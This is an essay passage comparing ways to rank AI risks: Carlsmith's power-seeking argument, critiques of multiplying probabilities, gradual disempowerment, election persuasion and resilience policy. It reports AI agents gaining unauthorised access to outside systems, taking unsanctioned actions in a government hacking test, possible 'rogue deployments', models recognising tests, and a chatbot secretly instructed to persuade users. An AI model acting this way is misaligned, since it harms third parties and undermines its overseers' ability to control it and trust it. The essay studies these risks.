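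Joseph Carlsmith tried to do better in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. The last two columns of the table lower and raise each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points.

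| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage, such as $1 trillion or more | 65% | 14% | 55% | 75% |
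| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| **Result** | | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Few people could defend 40 percent against 30 or 50 for any of these premises, yet changes that small can move the result between 1.8 and 12 percent. Carlsmith described his numbers as rough, and by May 2022 he had raised his own total to more than 10 percent. Events since then have made the first two premises much more likely. But even if both were certain, the result would rise only to about 10 percent, because most of the doubt is about the other four.

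Small changes to the estimate do not change the ranking. Even with the lower probabilities, and assuming that only half of these catastrophes kill everyone, the expected toll is 72 million, compared with 2 million for the pandemic in the earlier comparison. But a thorough sceptic who gave each of the six premises a 10 percent chance would arrive at a probability of one in a million, or at most 8,000 expected deaths, which would rank loss of control below the pandemic. Informed people do differ this much. Reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report gave overall probabilities ranging from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent.

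### Objections to multiplying many steps

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so every step they add lowers the total, whether or not it is a real obstacle.

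They also tend to forget that the steps are related. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal chances. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70, 90 and 60 percent if it is hard, and 10, 40 and 20 percent if it is easy. The averages are 40, 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 10 percent. But all three premises are more likely in the hard case, so the chance that they all hold is 19 percent. If the other premises stay the same, this raises the final estimate from about 5 percent to 9.5 percent. Carlsmith avoided this error by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, but a reader who estimates each premise separately may not.

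Another objection is that the list describes only one way humanity could lose control. It could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if people gave up control passively and no system needed to seize power. The product therefore estimates the risk of one kind of catastrophe and underestimates the risk of the whole category.

Multiplying probabilities has advantages. A detailed story about an AI takeover can seem more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely, and multiplication corrects for this. It also lets two people who disagree about the total find the premise they disagree on. The bias that Yudkowsky described can work in the opposite direction. If survival is said to require six separate successes, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity has only a 26 percent chance of surviving. Whoever writes the list influences the answer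 by deciding whether safety or disaster needs many things to happen, so it makes sense to try both and to distrust a conclusion that depends on that choice.

### The risk from present systems

Some of the premises can now be partly tested, because companies have deployed agents that plan and act for long periods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's argument also depends on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing) and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its tests. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and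 that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

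Their reason for agreeing is more worrying than the rating. Good safeguards might keep the risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low because of limited ability, each more capable model weakens the reassurance. In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk from an earlier Anthropic model "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used that model for weeks without a major incident.

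In September, OpenAI published six cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four included two that the company rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The delay is itself troubling, because people cannot correct a system if they don't know what it is doing.

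The rate of such behaviour depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems and no others as severe. That is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test of hacking ability in which a newer model, with internet access and some safeguards off, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate, about one in five, is a poor guide to ordinary use but may better indicate how often a capable agent would act this way when given a difficult goal and few restraints.

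These cases support Carlsmith's third premise, since companies that were trying to build well-behaved agents did not fully succeed. They offer much less support for the fourth, because the damage was far below $1 trillion, and almost none for the fifth. The closest evidence comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR studied the most capable internal models at four companies and concluded that agents there were plausibly both able and motivated to launch a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate on their own without people knowing. Keeping one running while people try to shut it down would be much harder than starting it, and disempowering humanity would be far harder still. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood.

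Better tests might narrow the disagreement, but in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and finds no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

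## The case for ranking gradual social harms as highly

AI could badly damage a society even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted, so better tests of the models would not reveal every danger. Companies could replace their workers, governments could watch their citizens more closely, and fake videos could leave people unsure what to believe. Some people therefore rank gradual social harms near the top, especially concentration of power, mass unemployment, inequality and the loss of shared facts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, 23.5 percent put the centralization of power among their top three concerns. Yet these harms might never produce a single incident large enough to meet the legal definitions of catastrophe.

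Some people rank gradual harms this highly because they think the harms could end as badly as an AI takeover. Others care more that some of the harm is already happening and so doesn't have to be predicted.

### How small harms could lead to collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is trivial but the total is not. Toby Ord, by contrast, wrote that a true existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event, which excludes accumulative ones by definition.

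Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, and its numbers are not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it hard to tell what is true, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments struggle to restore order because few people believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

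An analyst would probably attribute all this damage to a cyberattack. But suppose the same blackout would cost $100 billion in a healthy society and $2 trillion in a weakened one. The earlier harms then account for $1.9 trillion of the loss. If such a blackout has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, they add $19 billion a year to expected harm without causing an event of their own.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but argues that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread worldwide. It is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, though, since world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

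### Why governments and markets might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a final shock. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Another is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They think this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

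Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People therefore influence what the economy produces mostly by earning wages and spending them. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose business to companies that don't. Wages will shrink as a share of income, and people will have less influence over what the economy produces. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests this loss of influence could begin before AI replaces anyone outright. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

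Governments could change in a similar way. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they start.

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people's work. *Position* (2026), an argument for taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both are fairly rich countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. They better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say. Norway also has a lot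 of oil, but it was a stable democracy before the oil was found and has remained one. Governments can evidently stay accountable without depending on their citizens' taxes, at least if strong institutions exist before the money arrives.

Problems in one area could also spread to others. A company that grows rich by automating work can spend some of the money lobbying against limits on automation, much as tobacco companies used their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer get what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, in which case gradual harm would rank as high as an AI takeover in potential damage. An analyst could also classify this outcome as a passive loss of control.

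### The case from harms already happening

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. The editors' position is appealing because present harms have victims we could help now, and we don't have to discount those harms for the chance that they never happen.

But knowing that a harm is real is different from knowing how large it is. A certain loss of $5 billion a year is worse than a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $1 trillion (an expected loss of $1 billion a year), but not as bad as a 1-in-100 chance (an expected $10 billion). An observed harm also counts only if AI caused it, and the evidence for that varies a good deal.

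Harm is easiest to attribute to AI when AI makes the harmful material itself. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These videos would not exist without AI. But the increase is probably an inexact measure of the growth in harm, because the count depends on where analysts look, and some offenders would otherwise have sought out other abuse material.

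Job losses are harder to attribute to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment since late 2022 among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. The study adjusted for shocks that affected whole companies, but higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring might still have hit junior staff in these occupations hardest. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be right, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI plausibly caused some of the fall in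 their employment, but nobody has established how much.

Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased lending. That number is a poor guide to total damage because a near miss and a death each count as one incident.

### Why these harms resist damage estimates

Economists can put a dollar value on lost wages, but not on a population's lost influence over its government. Ordinary economic statistics, such as output, might even improve as the harm grows. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which output grows quickly while less and less of it has anything to do with what people want.

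Slow change is also easy to miss. If people's influence fell by 1 percent a year, they would lose 26 percent of it in 30 years. But if the best available measure went up or down by 3 percent a year for unrelated reasons, no single year would look alarming. By the time the trend was clear, many people would have grown up with it and might think it normal.

The deeper difficulty is that researchers lack a baseline, because they cannot withhold AI from half of a group of identical countries as they can withhold a model from half the volunteers in an experiment. Comparing real countries helps only a little, because those that adopt AI fastest also differ in wealth, education and politics, and AI-generated content crosses borders. Researchers therefore tend to study small parts of the problem that they can control, such as whether a chatbot can change someone's mind.

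### Election persuasion as a worked case

Chatbots are good at persuading people in experiments. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss a study in which a short conversation with a chatbot raised support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect lasted a month. Political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could be more persuasive than elite debaters, in a comparison that included four world champions.

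*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with almost 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so heavy use of persuasive AI might leave people with more false beliefs even if it never changed an election result.

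These experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also measured how often such conversations happen. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

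| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned, even though the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. The mentions were brief and had little effect. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, which would give a company a commercial reason to stop the hidden persuasion. However, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier, and gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions,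 which should have made it harder. The interval around their estimate also includes shifts large enough to decide a close election.

Few people now give chatbots much opportunity to influence their vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. If 8 percent of voters each had one conversation, all pushing in the same direction with the 21-point effect, the result would move by 1.7 points. With an effect of 2.5 points, which is closer to the one for presidential candidates, it would move by 0.2 points.

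None of this includes the cost of people losing trust in an election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election two days before the final round. It cited evidence of foreign interference in favour of Călin Georgescu, who had won the first round after polling at only 5 percent, according to International IDEA. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered a complete rerun. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) describes an aggressive campaign by bots and trolls and says that the annulment "gravely impacted" trust in the democratic process. It is unclear how much AI contributed. The cost of holding the election again could be calculated, but there is no accepted price for the lost trust, some of which the annulment itself caused.

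AI may discredit an election even if it changes few votes, as long as people suspect it changed many. For *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Americans during and after the 2024 election. People who thought they had seen more AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the results. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect a fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, describes a related danger, that people who have learned to expect deepfakes may reject genuine recordings.

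Suppose AI raises the chance that the public rejects a national election by one percentage point. The expected harm is $100 million if a rejected election costs $10 billion, and $10 billion if it costs $1 trillion. Persuasion experiments do not estimate either the probability or the cost.

### Whether societies can correct slow harms

Slow harms give people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. People are likely to resist losing their jobs and political influence. Workers organise, voters elect new governments and customers turn against products.

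Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would weaken the tools people need to correct these harms. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. This reply is good for the later stages but weaker for the early ones, when workers and voters still have plenty of power. It also applies better to concentration of power than to unemployment. A government that answers to its voters can tax AI profits and support the unemployed, but if a small group controls both the government and the AI, nobody else may be able to correct anything. Concentration of power therefore has a better claim to a high rank.

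Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička expects some of the worst disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, possibly before it arrives. If his objection is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually without resisting, but the total damage could still be large.

Inequality and distrust of institutions were growing long before chatbots existed, as many critics also point out, but a small share of a very large harm can still be large. If AI causes 5 percent of a social harm that costs $2 trillion a year, its share is $100 billion, several times the tens of billions that Karnofsky suggested for cyberattacks. However, the share could as easily be 1 percent or 15 percent, which gives anything from $20 billion to $300 billion. AI may also make older problems worse, for example by helping a company exploit a bad law more efficiently, and then there is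 no clear way to divide the damage between the law and the AI.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

People who prioritize present harms often also argue that warnings about extinction distract the public from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses.

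In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Participants in that experiment also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which suggests that they were not judging impact by the number of people who might die.

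Reading five headlines is a mild treatment, and warnings about extinction might affect more than public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether such warnings draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms. Even if funding for work on extinction rose while other work struggled, the cause might be hard to identify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success may explain why both investment in AI and fears of extinction grew. The paper does acknowledge a potential for distraction when technology executives resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves.

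## The case against steering by damage estimates

Anyone who ranks pathogens, AI takeover or the slow loss of political influence first has to estimate harms that have never happened on the scale they fear. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable to guide government priorities. They would rather make society better at absorbing many kinds of shock, which doesn't require knowing which is worst.

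Narayanan and Kapoor first made the argument about extinction, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using these forecasts to limit people's freedom, but not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts in their own planning. A government that bans open-weight models because of a 10 percent chance of extinction owes the people who wanted to use those models an explanation of where the 10 percent came from. A forecaster could justify the number with past frequencies, an accepted theory or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

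### Past frequencies and accepted theories

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. None of these reveals much about whether companies will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that a trend fitted to these deaths would give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

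A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but even if they were right, that would not settle whether people could control it. Carlsmith sets out his argument as a deduction from six premises, but the probability he gives each one is his own judgement.

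Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, so their argument is stronger against some estimates than others. It applies fully to AI takeover. For engineered pandemics, natural epidemics are some guide to the harm but not to its probability. For cybercrime, patchy records help in estimating both. Their April 2025 paper for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the broader claim that AI risk has no useful reference class, which is hard to defend for something like fraud.

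### Why a good record says little about rare events

Without records or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed professional forecaster gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of at least 100. Forecasters' track records are a poor guide to whom to trust, because they consist mostly of predictions about elections, wars and other ordinary events, and the usual scoring methods barely penalise exaggerating rare dangers.

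The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty is then 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. If the same forecaster gives 70 percent to an election result that comes true, and a rival gives it 60 percent, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.16. The forecaster's advantage of 0.07 on that one question offsets the penalties for 700 such exaggerated warnings.

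Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument by imagining two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. An evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, still requires about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

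This goes too far. So many questions are needed because the forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, roughly a thousand would be enough under the logarithmic score. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 500 unrelated events and is right, about five should happen, and the chance that none do is less than 1 percent. But success on 500 questions about, say, dam failures and freak weather would not show that someone understands AI. The lack of a reference class is the better objection, and the arithmetic of scoring adds less to it than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

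Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters have a reason to report numbers from the high end of their range. A forecaster might be 60 percent sure that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and otherwise think it is 2 percent. The best number to report is the average, 0.8 percent, although the forecaster believes the true chance is probably far lower. But an analyst needs that average to calculate expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good principle for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

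### Risk grids

Organisations without good data often sort harms on a grid called a risk matrix. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes a version that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means less than a 1 percent chance, and a 5 means more than 90 percent. The highest severity score covers a death or any loss above $10 million.

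The table uses those end points with invented bands in between. The likelihood score rises to 2 at 1 percent, 3 at 10 percent and 4 at 50 percent, and the severity score rises by one at each of $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million.

| Harm | Chance in a year | Loss | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot outage | 95% | $12,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | $11,400 |
| Billing errors | 11% | $110,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $12,100 |
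| Data breach | 9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $810,000 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.5% | $1 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $5 billion |

The grid ranks the four harms in exactly the wrong order. The pandemic comes last, with half the score of an outage, although its expected loss is more than 400,000 times as large. This is partly because the top band covers both $10 million and $1 trillion. But the grid also ranks the billing errors above the data breach, and neither is in an open-ended band. Ranking errors like these are especially likely when common harms are mild and rare ones are severe, as they often are with AI.

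Engineers and risk analysts have known about these problems for years. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether grids improve decisions. According to a summary from the engineering society SPE, rankings can also flip depending on whether a high score means a large risk or a small one. If 5 is the worst score and the two ratings are multiplied, a harm rated 5 and 1 (product 5) ranks below one rated 3 and 2 (product 6). If 1 is the worst score, the same harms are rated 1 and 5 (product 5) and 3 and 4 (product 12). A lower product now means greater danger, so the first harm ranks higher. The risk consultant Talbot (2018) still finds grids useful in workshops, partly because the discussion can be worth more than the rating.

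One could fix most of this by making each step on both scales ten times the one before and adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Any two harms whose totals differed by at least 2 would then be ranked correctly, provided neither was in an open-ended band. But this fix does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because it still requires probabilities that nobody knows.

### Resilience as the alternative

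*AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment in this group but not nuclear war. An asteroid named YR4 shows how such a risk can be resolved. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself within a decade, objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. The asteroid example partly supports this objection, since the risk was worth investigating even though it turned out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

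Their main recommendation is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no damage, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Against biological weapons, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. Against cyberattacks, they suggest AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report software flaws. Protecting the free press and fair labour markets would help against gradual social harm.

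Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals do depend on what kind of AI is developed. Releasing open models would spread power more widely and help defenders, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

All four camps could accept mandatory incident reporting. AI developers would have to tell a public agency about serious failures and attempted misuse, and the law would protect employees who reported what their company hid. People worried about pathogens would get a better count of attempts, which they badly need for their estimates. People worried about loss of control would learn about rogue agents sooner than they did when OpenAI took months to disclose two critical incidents. If companies also had to publish figures on how customers use their models, researchers could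 track the automation of jobs or the spread of political persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting among the policies that would help however AI develops. It would not prevent much harm by itself, though, so the camps would still have to decide on the more expensive measures.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare resilience with restrictions on who can have powerful AI. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They admit that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all of this. That is a serious weakness, because a restriction that one official can impose may protect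 people better than a resilience programme that would work better but that Congress never funds.

Others have reached similar recommendations from different starting points. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy. The legal research group LawAI, which sees a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years, also favours preparations that would be useful in a broad range of scenarios.

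Building resilience still requires prediction. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions with their agents, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, but still think events support their view that problems become visible before they cause serious harm. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had written in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central".

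### Priorities without numbers

A government that refuses to estimate risks still has to divide its budget. Suppose it has $1 billion to split between hospital cybersecurity and DNA screening, both of which would be useful in many futures. Any split implies a view about where the next dollar does more good, and others can check that view only if it is written down. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They wrote in 2025 that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and similar harms are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones, and a year later they singled out cyberattacks as urgent. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that explicit probabilities make people accountable for what they believe.

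A reader commented on the 2024 essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as they claim. They want policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A flood wall would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it is a waste of money if the river never rises. Their emphasis on freedom is a good reason to demand strong evidence before banning a model, but a much weaker reason to demand it before stockpiling vaccines.

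Rough estimates can also separate some harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts probabilities into levels that differ by a factor of ten, so an analyst does not have to choose between 2 and 3 percent. If a disaster that would kill 100 million people has a 0.01 to 1 percent chance of happening, its expected toll is 10,000 to 1 million deaths, which is higher than that of an accident certain to kill 1,000 people. But a pandemic with a 1 to 10 percent chance of killing 10 million people has an expected toll of 100,000 to 1 million, which overlaps with the disaster's range. With estimates this rough, an analyst can rank both catastrophes above the accident but cannot tell which of the two has the higher expected toll. The disaster's ranking also depends on the lower limit of 0.01 percent, which someone who thinks the true risk may be zero has no reason to accept.

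### Pricing imagined disasters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to better estimate the frequency and cost of events that have never happened. They think the difficulty starts before anyone assigns a probability, because analysts haven't imagined many of the things that could go wrong. In their procedure, one team writes a story of a catastrophe, specifying who does what and in which order. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency combines these figures with those for past events, publishes the result and commissions another story.

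If a scenario would happen $\lambda$ times a year on average and cost $\xi$ each time, its expected annual loss is $\lambda\xi$. Carpenter and colleagues suppose that an analyst who skips the exercise would still notice a share $\pi$ of this loss and miss the rest, $(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$. A $200 billion disaster that happens once a century on average has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst who noticed a quarter of that would miss $1.5 billion a year.

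This calculation measures the error against the underwriters' own estimate, which could be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues consider the danger that frightening stories will inflate the numbers. They keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can read a story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. They acknowledge that if the underwriters are also too anxious, a single story could push the total high enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason.

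The existing model for the procedure is a US terrorism insurance programme that mainly asks insurers to estimate what a fictional attack, such as one on Atlanta, would cost, not how likely it is. Underwriters can estimate the cost from the buildings and workers in the area, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify an estimate of the frequency of an unprecedented AI disaster. The procedure also excludes slow changes by design, so it would not help with gradual social harm.

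The stories could be useful even if the frequencies are worthless. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. If the same step, such as an unscreened order to a laboratory supplier, appears in many different stories, a government has reason to address that step without knowing which story is most likely.

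## What surveys of experts and forecasters can support

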